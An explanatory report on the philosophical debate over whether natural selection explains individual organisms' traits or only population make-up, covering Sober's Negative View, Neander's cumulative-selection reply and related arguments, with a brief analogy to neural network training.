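# Does natural selection explain the traits of individuals, or only the make-up of populations?

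## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Natural selection is the process by which traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common in a population over generations. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace, who arrived at the idea independently, made it public in 1858, and biologists have since used it to explain why living things suit their surroundings. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether it explains the traits of individuals or only the make-up of populations. For example, nearly all humans have opposable thumbs, presumably in large part because of selection among human ancestors. The disagreement is about whether that selection also explains why you in particular have them.

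In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that selection explains the make-up of populations but never the traits of the individuals in them. This can seem wrong at first, since whatever explains why everybody has a certain kind of thumb ought to explain why you do. The philosopher Karen Neander published a first reply in 1988, and the debate has continued since. Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions*, points out that the dispute is conceptual rather than empirical, because both sides accept the biology in each other's examples. They disagree about which facts a given piece of biology explains, and the answer depends a good deal on how one words the question.

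### The biological terms

A population shows variation when its members differ, say in colour or leg length. New variants ultimately come from mutation, a change in the genetic material that an organism can pass on. Inheritance is the passing of that material from parents to offspring, and it is why offspring tend to resemble their parents. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* defines fitness as the number of offspring that an individual of a given type is expected to leave. An individual may leave more or fewer offspring than expected, as when a very fit animal dies young.

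In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry sets out: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness is heritable. Darwin illustrated his argument with a pack of wolves. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more cubs. The cubs inherit the long legs, and the cycle repeats.

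Writers use the word "selection" both for part of this cycle and for all of it. In what the encyclopedia calls the focused sense, selection is only the step at which some variants out-reproduce others, and inheritance is separate. In the capacious sense, selection is the whole cycle, which includes inheritance and can repeat. The encyclopedia treats these as two legitimate uses, not as rival theories. The choice between them can affect the present dispute, because one round of sorting is a very different explanation of a person's thumb from a thousand rounds with mutations in between.

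Frequencies can also change with no help from fitness, and biologists call this drift. Picture an urn of coloured balls and a person in a blindfold who draws some out. A large handful will have roughly the same mix of colours as the urn, while a small one may easily come out mostly red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* entry uses the urn to illustrate what the philosopher John Beatty called indiscriminate sampling, in which the physical differences between organisms play no part in deciding which of them become parents. In selection those differences do play a part. (The picture is imperfect, as the entry admits, since balls have no offspring.)

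It can be hard to tell selection from chance in nature. In the 1950s biologists argued over the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis*, whose shells are mostly pink in some populations and mostly yellow or brown in others. Each colour may have been the fitter one where it was common, or chance may have been a major cause of the pattern. The philosopher Roberta Millstein proposes classifying by the process rather than its result. On her view, if heritable differences caused the differences in reproduction, the process was selection, even if the outcome was unlikely.

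### Ten dark organisms and ninety pale ones

A hypothetical population has 100 organisms, ten dark and ninety pale. They reproduce asexually, so each has a single parent. Offspring always have their parent's colour, and parents die after reproducing. Each dark organism leaves exactly two offspring and each pale one leaves exactly one, which rules out drift.

The next generation has 20 dark organisms and 90 pale ones, so the proportion of dark organisms has risen from 10% to about 18%.

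Population geneticists have more than one way to describe such a change (the Price equation, for instance, measures selection by a statistical association between trait and number of offspring), but for asexual organisms the simplest is a formula for the new frequency. Let *p* be the present share of dark organisms and *q* the share of pale ones, with fitnesses *W*₁ and *W*₂. Then the share of dark organisms in the next generation is

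$$p' = \frac{W_1\,p}{W_1\,p + W_2\,q}$$

which here comes to (2 × 0.1) / (2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 0.2 / 1.1, the same 18%. The top line counts the dark offspring and the bottom line counts all the offspring, both per member of the old generation. Only the ratio of the two fitnesses matters. If dark organisms left four offspring and pale ones two, the population would be twice as large and dark would still stand at 18%.

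The ratio of dark to pale organisms doubles each generation, so dark organisms make up 64% of the population after four generations and more than 99% after ten.

Yet no organism has changed colour. Every dark organism was dark for its whole life, and so was its parent. The difference in fitness directly explains why the population is now 18% dark when it used to be 10%. But if someone asks why a particular one of the twenty dark offspring is dark, the obvious reply is that it had a dark parent. Sober and his critics disagree about whether the difference in fitness is any part of the answer to that second question.

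Unlike the population in the example, real populations undergo mutation. LibreTexts describes a macaque with a laboratory strain of an immunodeficiency virus, which received an antiviral drug twelve weeks after infection. The amount of virus in its blood began to fall, then climbed again as a mutation that gave resistance to the drug appeared and spread. The resistant variant was undetectable in week 13, and by week 20 it had replaced the original. Explaining how the resistant variant took over does not automatically explain how a resistant virus came to exist in the first place.

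### Neander's three questions

In replying to Sober, Neander made that separation explicit and added a developmental question, which is how an individual comes to have the trait as it grows. An example is how a human embryo, with its genes and supply of nutrients, forms a thumb that can press against the fingers. The persistence question is why the trait, once it existed, stayed and spread. The creation question is how the genetic plan for the trait arose.

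Everyone in the debate agrees that embryology and genetics answer the developmental question, and that selection can answer the persistence question, as it does in the example of the dark and pale population. The creation question is harder. For a trait that needs only one mutation, like the resistance in the macaque's virus, "a mutation produced it" may be a complete answer. But a thumb needs many genetic changes to occur in the same line of descent, and the history of the population may affect how likely that was.

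None of these three questions is quite the question of why you have the traits you do. The developmental question comes closest because it concerns an individual, but it is about how your thumb grew. A complete account of your months in the womb could still leave open whether the births and deaths of remote ancestors also help explain why you have a thumb. *Natural Selection's Explanatory Scope* (McLoone 2022) likewise separates the debate about the traits of individuals from the debates about trait frequencies and the origin of novel traits. An answer to one question may settle another, but showing that it does requires an argument.

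### Types, tokens and contrasts

Much of the confusion comes from sentences like "selection explains the opposable thumb", which could refer to the thumb in general or to one person's thumb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Types and Tokens* defines a type as a general sort of thing and its tokens as its particular concrete instances. The word "banana", for example, contains three tokens of one letter type, *a*. Similarly, the opposable thumb is a trait type, and the thumb on your right hand is a trait token. The persistence and creation questions are about the type, while the developmental question and the question of whether selection explains why you have your thumb are about tokens.

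The other tool is contrastive explanation. When people ask why something happened, they often have an alternative in mind, and what counts as a good answer depends on that alternative. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, calls the alternative the foil and gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years. It won't explain why the famine struck India rather than another country where the rains also failed. To explain that, one might cite the government's failure to store food. The famine and its causes are the same in both cases, but the foil is different.

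Suppose Helgeson takes the subway to work and arrives at 9:00, but would have arrived at about 9:30 on foot. Taking the subway is a candidate for explaining why Helgeson arrived at 9:00 rather than 9:30. It passes a minimum test, which is that the supposed cause could have been absent and the foil (here, arriving at 9:30) could have occurred. Passing this test may not be enough for an explanation, but there is little to discuss if a candidate fails it. In this example, the same person obviously arrives at work in both cases.

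Helgeson then states Sober's question with the foil spelled out. Suppose an organism, O, has an adaptation, meaning a trait that selection has promoted. Does selection explain why O has the trait rather than *that very organism* lacking it? A similar-sounding question is why there is an organism with the trait here rather than a different organism without it, and Sober allows that selection may well answer that one. In the dark and pale population, the first question is why a given dark offspring is dark rather than pale, and the second is why the new generation has twenty dark members rather than ten. If the "rather than" is left out of either question, people can easily answer one while believing they have answered the other.

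The two main positions are named for their answers to the question about O. The Negative View is that selection cannot explain why a given individual has one trait rather than another. The Positive View is that selection can, at least sometimes, help explain this. Neander used "Negative View" for a different claim, that selection only weeds out variants and plays no part in producing new ones. This report calls that claim the non-creative view, because one can reject it and still hold the Negative View.

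### One network in one training run

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training run takes them from their initial values to their final ones. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. At each step, a computer works out the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, and moves every parameter the opposite way: new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient. *Machine Learning* (2025) calls this rule gradient descent and notes that it lowers the loss if the step size is small enough. For example, suppose a network has one parameter, currently 1, and the loss is the square of its distance from 3. The loss is 4 and the gradient is −4, so a step size of 0.1 moves the parameter to 1.4 and the loss falls to 2.56.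 In practice, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, each step uses the gradient from a small random batch of examples instead of all the data. The order of the data is therefore random, as are the initial parameters, and a number called the random seed fixes both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that its training runs had no other source of randomness.

People who build and study these systems often say that training "selects for" a property, such as accurate prediction or a polite manner. This raises the same question as the thumb. If a trained network is reliably polite, does its training explain why *this* network is polite rather than rude, or only why polite networks are common among the networks such training produces? The population can be a real one. For *PolyPythias* (2025), researchers trained language models of five sizes with nine new seeds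 each, 45 runs in all. How a single network's starting point affects the finished network is also an open question. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) examines which parts of a network's final performance come from the initial condition and which parts of that condition training erases.

The analogy with biology is only partial, however. The dark organisms became more common without any of them changing, whereas gradient descent repeatedly changes the parameters of a single network, even if no other network is trained.

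## Sober's argument that selection explains only the make-up of populations

Sober's 1984 book, *The Nature of Selection*, introduces the argument with a non-biological example in which someone wants to know why all the children in a room read at third-grade level.

One way to answer is to explain each child separately. Perhaps one had a patient teacher and another had a father who read aloud every evening. Each of these is a developmental explanation, an account of how an individual acquired a property during its lifetime. Together, they also explain the fact about the room.

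The other answer is that the school lets children into the room only if they already read at third-grade level. This is a selectional explanation, which accounts for a group's make-up by what entered it, stayed in it or multiplied in it, with no member changing. It explains why everyone in the room reads at that level, but not why any particular child does. A girl in the room could already read at that level before she was admitted. If the school had admitted only fifth-grade readers, she would not be in the room, but she would still read at third-grade level.

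The admission rule explains which children are in the room. The question about the room is why it contains these children rather than others, while the question about the girl is why she reads at her level rather than at another.

### Lewontin's contrast between Darwin and Lamarck

Sober took this way of thinking about evolution largely from Lewontin, whose 1983 essay "Darwin's Revolution" separated transformational theories of evolution from variational ones. In a transformational theory, a species changes because its members do. The standard example is the theory of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who wrote half a century before Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In his account, giraffes stretch for high leaves, their necks lengthen a little, and their young inherit the longer necks. A Lamarckian explains why giraffes have long necks by adding up what happened to individual giraffes,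 just as one can add up the children's reading lessons.

In a variational theory, the members already differ, and the number of each sort changes. Sober's textbook *Philosophy of Biology* (2000) illustrates the difference with rabbits. A rabbit that learns to avoid the places where foxes live changes during its own lifetime. But when camouflage spreads through a population because foxes catch the conspicuous rabbits, no rabbit changes colour. In the terms of the classroom example, Lamarck gave a developmental explanation of the species and Darwin gave a selectional one.

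Darwin himself did not rely on selection alone. An essay in The New York Review of Books points out that he worried about where new variation came from, since blending inheritance would soon dilute any new variant. In later editions of the *Origin* he therefore allowed that the environment could directly cause heritable changes, which is Lamarck's mechanism. Sober's contrast is best read as a contrast between two kinds of explanation, which a single biologist can combine.

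### Nozick and Cummins

Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, credits Robert Nozick and Robert Cummins with similar observations before Sober, in 1974 and 1975, but regards Sober as the first to spell out the view and defend it in detail. Nozick made his in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a work of political philosophy that discusses explanations that appeal to a filter, which lets through only things that fit a certain pattern. Helgeson also lists Fred Dretske, along with Cummins, as a lesser influence on Sober.

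Cummins, writing about biological functions, objected to explaining why an organ is present by saying what it does. The example in Cummins's *Functional Analysis* is the contractile vacuole, a structure in some single-celled organisms that pumps out excess water. Without it, those living in fresh water would burst. Cummins rejected the inference that because the vacuole helps its owners survive, and so contributes to its own continued presence, its usefulness explains why they have it.

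Cummins thought this was a basic misunderstanding of evolution. Whether an organism has a vacuole depends on the genetic plan it inherits, and only mutation alters the plan. If a mutation produces a plan for a new structure, the organisms that inherit the plan will have the structure whether it helps or harms them. More organisms may later inherit the plan if the structure is helpful, and fewer if it is harmful, but this doesn't change what the plan specifies.

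Cummins argues that an organism's success does not affect its inherited characteristics. Selection therefore differs from the feedback mechanisms people sometimes compare it to, such as a thermostat, in which the temperature of the room affects the heater. He writes that "natural selection cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set." So the usefulness of vacuoles can explain why there are organisms with vacuoles, but not why those organisms have them.

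Cummins mentions that some marine species also have the vacuole, although their problem is too little water rather than too much. He takes this as a clue that the usual explanation is mistaken. The vacuole is almost certainly present for the same reason in marine and freshwater species, so the explanation can't depend on pumping out excess water. This seems weaker than the rest of the argument. If the marine species inherited the vacuole from freshwater ancestors, its usefulness to those ancestors could be part of the history of both groups.

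An organism's success can't change the genes it was born with, but the success of many organisms may influence which plans later mutations produce. Neander's reply from cumulative selection depends on this difference.

### Selection of and selection for

The 1984 book also introduced a distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, which is easy to confuse with the one between populations and individuals. Sober illustrates it with a sorting toy. In a retelling by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, someone pours a mixture of round and square marbles onto a filter with round holes. All the round marbles happen to be red, and none of the square ones are. Only red marbles come out, but they get through because they are round. A round green marble would get through too.

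According to Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait if the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, whatever the reason. In the toy, there is selection of both red marbles and round ones, since they are the same marbles, but there is selection only for being round.

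The two can even point in opposite directions. The textbook has a herd of zebras that differ in speed and in resistance to disease. Suppose fitness is 4 for a fast, resistant zebra, 3 for a fast, vulnerable one, 2 for a slow, resistant one and 1 for a slow, vulnerable one. Resistance is then worth one extra offspring to any zebra. If half the herd is fast, and speed has nothing to do with resistance, the average fitnesses are

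$$\text{resistant: } \tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2) = 3 \qquad \text{vulnerable: } \tfrac{1}{2}(3) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = 2$$

Suppose instead that every fast zebra is vulnerable to disease and every slow one resistant, perhaps because one gene affects both traits. Then the vulnerable zebras have a fitness of 3 and the resistant ones 2. Vulnerability will spread through the herd even though it is bad for every zebra that has it, because selection for speed results in selection of vulnerable zebras.

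This distinction sorts traits by their role in causing reproductive success, and doesn't explain how any organism got its traits. "There was selection for speed" means that being fast helped zebras leave offspring. It leaves open whether that selection helps explain why a given zebra is fast. A biologist who has shown that selection was for speed and not for vulnerability has settled a causal question about the herd, but could still take either side in the dispute about individuals.

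### Why offspring need a further argument

The children could read before the school selected them. Similarly, if a collector buys only slow clocks, that explains why the collection contains only slow clocks, but each clock was already slow in the shop. In Witteveen's example, Rose only dates people with blue eyes, which explains why all of Rose's partners have had blue eyes. But Thom, the current partner, had blue eyes before they met, and would have had them even if Rose had preferred brown.

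Natural selection differs from these cases because it often acts on parents before their offspring exist. When long-necked giraffes were out-reproducing short-necked ones, a giraffe born a century later did not yet exist. So one can't simply say that it already had a long neck and was then selected. Extending the conclusion from the classroom to organisms requires further argument.

There is also a simple argument that selection helps explain the traits of individuals. Past selection for thumbs helps explain why your ancestors reproduced, and so helps explain why you exist. If you had never existed you wouldn't have a thumb, so whatever explains why you exist would seem to help explain why you have one.

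Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, shows that this argument leads to an absurd conclusion. If some of your ancestors also did better because they had an appendix, the same steps would imply that past selection for the appendix helps explain why you have an opposable thumb. The mistake is in the last step, since something can explain why an individual exists without explaining why it has a given trait.

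Sober made the same point with an analogy. A diner's sweet tooth explains why the diner orders dessert, and so why the waiter brings one, but not why the dessert is cake rather than ice cream. Likewise, selection can explain why there are offspring, and how many, without explaining why they have one trait rather than another.

The analogy defeats the simple argument, but it doesn't establish Sober's own view. Birch points out that it shows only that selection *could* explain an organism's existence without explaining its traits. A sweet tooth might explain why someone has cake rather than cheese. Sober needed a separate argument to show that selection never explains traits in this way.

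### The argument of 1995

Sober gave that argument in *Natural Selection and Distributive Explanation* (1995), a reply to Neander. The argument uses a small family tree of organisms that each have one parent. Some have trait G and others have an alternative, B, and selection favours G. Organism 2 has B and leaves no offspring. Organism 3 has G and leaves two offspring, organisms 4 and 5, which also have G.

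Sober agrees that selection explains why organism 3 has two offspring and organism 2 has none. But he argues that it doesn't explain why organism 4 has G rather than B, because organisms 4 and 5 would still have had the same traits if organism 2 had reproduced or if organism 3 had left more than two offspring.

Birch, who goes on to reject the argument, sets it out in steps. With one addition that the philosopher Joel Pust showed it needs, it runs like this:

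1. Selection for G over B helps explain why organism 4 has G rather than B only if organism 4 would have had B had selection favoured B over G.
2. Organism 4 could not have been the offspring of any organism except organism 3.
3. Had selection favoured B over G, organism 3 would either have left no offspring or have left offspring with the same traits as its actual ones.
4. So it is not true that organism 4 would have had B had selection favoured B.
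5. So selection for G over B does not help explain why organism 4 has G rather than B.

Imagine surroundings in which B is the better trait. Organism 3 still has G, because it inherited G and the surroundings don't alter its genes. It may die young, and then organism 4 never exists. Or it may be lucky and reproduce anyway, and then organism 4 has G, because that is the only version organism 3 can pass on. Organism 2 probably does well and leaves offspring with B, but Pust's addition rules out counting one of them as organism 4 born to a different parent. So organism 4 either has G or doesn't exist.

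The same reasoning applies to the population of ten dark and ninety pale organisms, in which each dark organism leaves two offspring and each pale one leaves one. If the two fitnesses were swapped, the next generation would have 10 dark members and 180 pale ones instead of 20 and 90, and the share of dark organisms would fall to about 5% instead of rising to about 18%. Selection explains this difference in the population. But of the twenty dark offspring that actually existed, ten would still exist and be dark, and the other ten would never have been born, so the swap would not have turned any of them pale.

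### The assumptions behind it

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its assumptions. Critics have challenged several.

The most general is the rule in step 1, that a cause explains one outcome rather than another only if a different cause would have brought about the other outcome. This rule, called the simple counterfactual criterion, applies to explanation in general. Later defenders of the Negative View rely on it too. The philosopher Denis Walsh, for example, asks whether changing *just* the selective regime, meaning the conditions that determine which variants do better, would change an individual's genes. "Just" means that the parent's genes stay the same while the environment favours a different trait, so the answer must be no.

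Step 2 holds an organism's parentage fixed, which Sober seems to have taken for granted in 1995. Helgeson observes that Sober assumes without comment that the offspring of one parent and the offspring of another are two different individuals. This assumption is natural for organisms with a single parent, but it is about identity, and no experiment on organisms 3 and 4 would test it.

Step 3 assumes that organism 4's trait depends only on what it inherits from organism 3. If the rest of the population also affected how organism 4 developed, a change in selection might alter the trait through its development. The step is hard to fault for traits that genes alone fix, but the Negative View is usually stated for traits in general, which include an organism's build and behaviour as well as its genes.

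Finally, the family tree covers only one trait in one kind of organism, but Sober's conclusion is about all traits in all organisms. Real organisms often have two parents, and many of their traits depend on many genes. Walsh and others have argued that the reasoning still applies in these cases, while Neander thinks that traits that depend on many genes are an exception.

### What selection still explains, on Sober's view

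Sober thinks selection explains more than the usual summary, "populations but not individuals", suggests. Selection explains why a trait is common or rare and why its frequency changes. It also explains some facts about individuals, such as why organism 3 survived to reproduce and organism 2 didn't, and how many offspring each left. It can even help explain why organism 4 exists. Sober denies only that selection explains why an existing individual has one heritable trait rather than another.

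In a passage from the 1984 book that Helgeson quotes, Sober says that selection can't explain why a given giraffe has a long neck, but may explain why the population is made up of giraffes with long necks and not of different giraffes without them. Sober's textbook definition of an adaptation is less carefully worded. It describes a trait that "members of the population now have" because of past selection for it. On Sober's view, this should mean that selection explains why the population consists of members with the trait, but a reader could easily take it to mean that selection explains why each member has it.

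On the Negative View, as Witteveen states it, only inheritance and development can explain why an individual has the traits it does. Organism 4 has G because organism 3 had G and passed it on, and because organism 4 then developed normally. For a single trait, this explanation seems complete.

The Negative View is less satisfying for the fit between an organism and its surroundings. Birch gives the example of a chameleon that crawls out of its egg, climbs a tree and catches a fly with its tongue. You could know everything about how the tongue and claws grew and still wonder why this animal is so well suited to catching flies in trees. The natural answer is that selection among its ancestors favoured good fly-catchers. If being well adapted is a trait of the individual chameleon, the Negative View rules out that answer, and Birch thinks it leaves the animal's adaptedness without any explanation.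 A defender could reply that the tongue, the claws and the tree each have an explanation, and that there is no further fact about this chameleon to explain. Still, many people would find that hard to accept, which is one reason the Negative View has met so much resistance.

Sober's argument does not commit him to the non-creative view. The family tree starts with G and B both in existence and leaves out how either arose. Cummins's remark about trimming the set goes further, because it suggests that selection has no part in producing the plans it trims. Neander took Sober to be relying on such a view, and her first reply attacked it.

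## Neander's reply from cumulative selection

Neander first answered Sober in *What Does Natural Selection Explain?* (1988) and developed the answer in *Pruning the Tree of Life* (1995). Sober responded with the family-tree argument in 1995, and Neander replied in *Explaining Complex Adaptations* the same year.

Neander was mainly interested in traits like the thumb, which need many genetic changes in one line of descent. In outline, the argument runs:

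1. Selection changes which genotypes, or sets of genes, are common in a population.
2. New genotypes arise by altering or recombining existing ones, so which genotypes are common now affects which new ones are likely to arise next.
3. So past selection affects which new genotypes arise.
4. Later individuals inherit those genotypes, and have many of their traits because of them.
5. So past selection helps explain why those individuals have those traits.

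The first three steps support the creative view, the claim that selection helps bring new kinds of trait into existence. The last two extend it to individuals by relying on how causal explanation works. Martínez and Moya (2011), in *Natural Selection and Multi-Level Causation*, quote the 1988 paper's remark that "causal explanations are elastic creatures", which one can stretch back in time as far as is practical. You have a thumb because of genes you inherited from your parents, who inherited them from theirs. Far enough back, those genes came together for the first time, and Neander says that earlier selection was a large part of what made this likely.

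Nothing in this requires selection to alter the genes of a living organism, which Cummins had rightly said it can't do.

### Why a stack of sieves is not enough

According to Nanay's *Can Cumulative Selection Explain Adaptation?* (2005), Neander makes this claim only for cumulative selection and concedes Sober's point where selection is not cumulative. Nanay's example of non-cumulative selection is a pool of clay crystals in which one kind grows faster than the rest. Eventually only that kind is left, but its structure is the same as it was at the start.

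The phrase "cumulative selection" comes from Richard Dawkins's book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). Dawkins uses it for selection in which the results of each sorting go into the next, unlike single-step selection, in which things are sorted only once.

Neander thought this definition was too broad, because a stack of sieves satisfies it. Suppose someone pours gravel through a coarse mesh, then a medium one, then a fine one. Whatever passes one mesh goes on to the next, as Dawkins requires. But the fine mesh alone would have let through the same stones, because the upper meshes do not affect which sizes of stone there are to sort.

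Neander's corrected definition therefore requires earlier rounds of selection to change the odds of the variants that arise in later rounds. If they don't, the selection is single-step however often it is repeated, as when someone tosses a coin a hundred times and keeps the heads. Arthur (2026) draws the same distinction in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, arguing that a stack of sieves filters a fixed stock, while cumulative selection needs a continuing supply of new variation.

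### The lottery

Neander uses a lottery to show how much this matters. A machine has seven holes, and on each try every hole receives a number from 1 to 30. The aim is to match a given sequence of seven numbers. If each hole is an independent draw, the chance of matching all seven on one try is 1 in

$$30^7 = 21{,}870{,}000{,}000$$

(Neander's paper has 656,100,000,000, which is 30⁸, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) At one try per second, a full match would take almost 700 years on average.

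Now suppose that a hole keeps its number once it has the right one, and only the other holes draw again. With all seven holes open, there is about a 21% chance of at least one match on the first try. Progress slows as the holes fill, and the last hole alone takes 30 tries on average. Adding up the approximate wait for each successive match gives

$$\frac{30}{7}+\frac{30}{6}+\frac{30}{5}+\frac{30}{4}+\frac{30}{3}+\frac{30}{2}+\frac{30}{1} \approx 78$$

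The exact average is about 77, because two holes sometimes match on the same try. So the wait falls from nearly 700 years to a little over a minute.

The gap widens quickly for longer sequences. If *L* is the number of holes and *p* is the chance of a match in each, Arthur's model gives average waits of

$$T_{\text{random}} = \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{L} \qquad T_{\text{cumulative}} \approx \frac{\ln L + 0.577}{p}$$

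With 14 holes instead of seven, the cumulative search takes about 96 tries on average, only about 20 more than before, while the random search takes nearly 500 billion billion tries. Making more guesses does not help the random search much. Arthur calculates that a billion searchers, each making a billion random guesses, could expect to find a sequence of only about 12 letters.

The lottery is unrealistic in several ways, one of which is that it has a target, whereas evolution does not. Arthur answers that the model is only meant to show how long it would take to reach something as unlikely as an eye from a simple beginning, and does not assume that an eye was evolution's target.

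A more serious idealisation is that every correct number counts as progress, whatever order the numbers arrive in. In a real organism, a genetic change that will be useful later may be useless or harmful now. Arthur illustrates this with a word puzzle, turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time. Four changes are enough if any string of letters is allowed along the way. If every step has to be a word, one route takes five changes (HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL), and for some pairs of words there may be no route at all. In the strictest version of the lottery, only one hole can make progress at a time, and a full match takes about 210 tries, which is nearly three times as many as before but still far fewer than 22 billion.

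The machine must also keep its matches. In living things, inheritance preserves earlier improvements, but imperfectly, because a mutation can undo them. Arthur shows that above a certain rate of such losses, the search becomes effectively random again.

The lottery is equally fast whether someone copies the correct numbers onto a new ticket each time or keeps correcting the same ticket, but the choice greatly affects what the process explains. If someone keeps correcting one ticket, the process plainly explains why that ticket now has a 7 in the third place, where it used to have a 12. In evolution, however, each improvement appears in a new organism, and its parent keeps the genes it had. The lottery is good evidence that selection can produce complicated traits in a reasonable time, but picturing a single ticket may make the further step to explaining the traits of individuals seem easier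 than it is.

### Two ways to change the odds

Neander gives two biological examples of how selection changes the odds. In the first, a trait needs version A2 of one gene and version B2 of another. One organism in a population of 100 asexual organisms has A2. If a single B2 mutation then occurs, and is equally likely to occur in any of the 100, the chance that it occurs in the organism with A2 is 1%.

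If A2 is useful by itself and selection has already spread it to the whole population, the chance that a B2 mutation will occur in an individual with A2 is 100%. Selection has raised that chance without making the B2 mutation itself any more likely.

Drift could in principle have the same effect, since only A2's frequency matters for B2. But a new variant that makes no difference to fitness has only about a 1% chance of spreading through a whole population of 100. Selection makes a useful variant much more likely to spread, so over a long series of such steps, selection is far more likely than drift to build something useful.

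The second example concerns the mutations themselves. A gene has three versions, G1, G2 and G3, each slightly better than the one before. G1 is genetically closer to G2 than to G3, so a mutation straight from G1 to G3 is much rarer than one from G2 to G3. The more copies of G2 there are, the greater the chance that one will mutate to G3.

Suppose, for illustration, that in a population of 100, each G2 organism has a 1 in 10,000 chance per generation of producing a G3 offspring, and G1 organisms almost never do. If only one organism in each generation is G2, the chance of a G3 appearing within 100 generations is about 1%. If selection has already made all 100 organisms G2, the chance is about 63%.

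Martínez and Moya compare this to a point that the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky made in 1974. The mutations a gene can undergo depend on its structure, and its structure depends on its history, which includes past selection. Mutation is therefore random in that it occurs regardless of what the organism needs, but it is more likely to produce some genes than others because it alters the genes that selection and chance have left in place.

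### Would we have existed anyway?

A defender of the non-creative view might accept all these figures and still object that selection only removes organisms. On this view, if there had been no selection, everything that actually lived would still have lived, along with all the creatures that selection removed, and you would still have your thumb.

Neander's first answer is that resources such as food and space are limited. If selection had not removed some organisms, they would have used some of these resources, and many of the organisms that did survive, including some of our ancestors, would have gone without.

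The second answer is that selection affects who mates with whom. If the slow, short-legged wolves in Darwin's example had not starved, some of them would have mated with wolves that in fact had long-legged partners, and different cubs would have been born. After a few generations, hardly any of the actual wolves would have been born. Neander compares selection to pruning, which, in a line that Nanay quotes, "channels and directs new growth" as well as cutting away the old.

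Both answers seem right, and they dispose of the picture of a crowded world with us still in it. But they help the Positive View less than they seem to. They show that without selection we would probably not have *existed*, which Sober's argument allows. As Birch showed with the appendix and the thumb, explaining why an individual exists is not yet explaining why it has a given trait. (Nanay later used limited resources in a separate argument for the Positive View, which puts the weight on them and not on selection being cumulative.)

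### Sober's response

Sober accepted much of this in 1995. As Arthur notes, Sober agrees with Neander that cumulative selection is the basic way random variation leads to adaptations. But he denied that any of it explains "why particular individuals have the traits they have," a phrase that Martínez and Moya quote.

The two-gene case shows how both of these can seem true. The B2 mutation is equally likely to occur in any of the 100 organisms, so the chance that it occurs in a particular organism with A2 is 1%, whether that organism is the only one with A2 or all 100 have it.

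| | A2 in one organism | A2 in all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B2 lands on *some* organism with A2 | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that B2 lands on *this* organism with A2 | 1% | 1% |

The spread of A2 makes the combination a hundred times more likely to appear somewhere, but no more likely to appear in this organism. The same is true in the other example. Each G2 organism has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a G3 offspring, however many other G2 organisms there are. Selection raises the chance of a G3 by supplying more organisms that could produce one.

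Sober explains why this organism has A2 in the same way he did for organism 4, by saying that it inherited the trait from its parent. If selection had worked against A2, this organism might never have been born, but it would not have been born with A1. The same is true of any descendants that inherit both A2 and B2.

Neander could object that the second row of the table assumes too much, because it starts from an organism that already exists and has A2, and selection may be the reason any such organism exists. Sober would agree, and add that this is again a fact about which organisms exist. Whether Neander can take the objection further depends on whether this same organism could have had a parent with A1. If it could, selection may have improved its chances of having A2 by making A2 common.

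Helgeson (2012), in *Why you have one trait rather than another*, raises a related difficulty with extending explanations back in time. Helgeson argues that Sober's critics chain explanations together, from selection through some intermediate event to the individual's trait, and misunderstand how "rather than" works in such a chain. In Sober's family tree, selection explains why organism 3 had offspring rather than none, and organism 3's genes explain why organism 4 has G rather than B. Each explanation is fine by itself, but the alternative in the first is having no offspring and the alternative in the second is having B, so combining them does not show that selection explains why organism 4 has G rather than B.

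This doesn't refute Neander's remark about elastic explanations. If the question is how organism 4 came to have G, with no alternative in mind, it seems natural to mention that its parent survived, and why. Citing the parent's survival is harder to justify when the question is why organism 4 has G instead of B.

### Where the exchange stalled

Neander argued in her rejoinder that selection does more than distribute existing genotypes and phenotypes (an organism's phenotype is its observable traits). Martínez and Moya quote her claim that selection has a crucial role in "determining which new phenotypes and genotypes will emerge." The lottery and the two biological examples support this claim well, but Sober can accept it without giving up the Negative View, because it is about which kinds of trait appear. Birch points out that the Negative View leaves room for selection to explain why trait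 types arise.

Neander thought Sober based his conclusion on the non-creative view, so refuting that view seemed to remove the support for the Negative View. Helgeson agrees that the non-creative view is false but does not find it in Sober's reasoning, and Walsh complained in 1998 that Neander had mistaken what the dispute was about. The family-tree argument does seem to work without the non-creative view.

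Nanay thinks the disagreement between Sober and Neander is more than a difference between the focused and capacious senses of "selection". The philosopher David Hull's capacious definition counts mutation as part of the cycle, so if mutation helps explain an individual's traits, selection does too. Nanay rejects this as too easy a way to defeat Sober. Sober and Neander mean different things by "cumulative selection", but Nanay thinks they are both asking about the same part of Hull's cycle, namely whether the survival of some organisms and the death of others helps explain the traits of later ones.

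In *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, Cheng argues that the two sides misunderstand each other because they are trying to explain different things. Defenders of the Positive View want to explain a whole fact, such as this animal's having a thumb, while defenders of the Negative View want to explain only one contrastive aspect of it, why this animal has a thumb rather than lacking one. Cheng considers both worth explaining. This account fits the 1995 exchange well, since Neander kept adding to the history behind the trait and Sober kept replying that the additions didn't bear on why an individual has the trait rather than lacking it.

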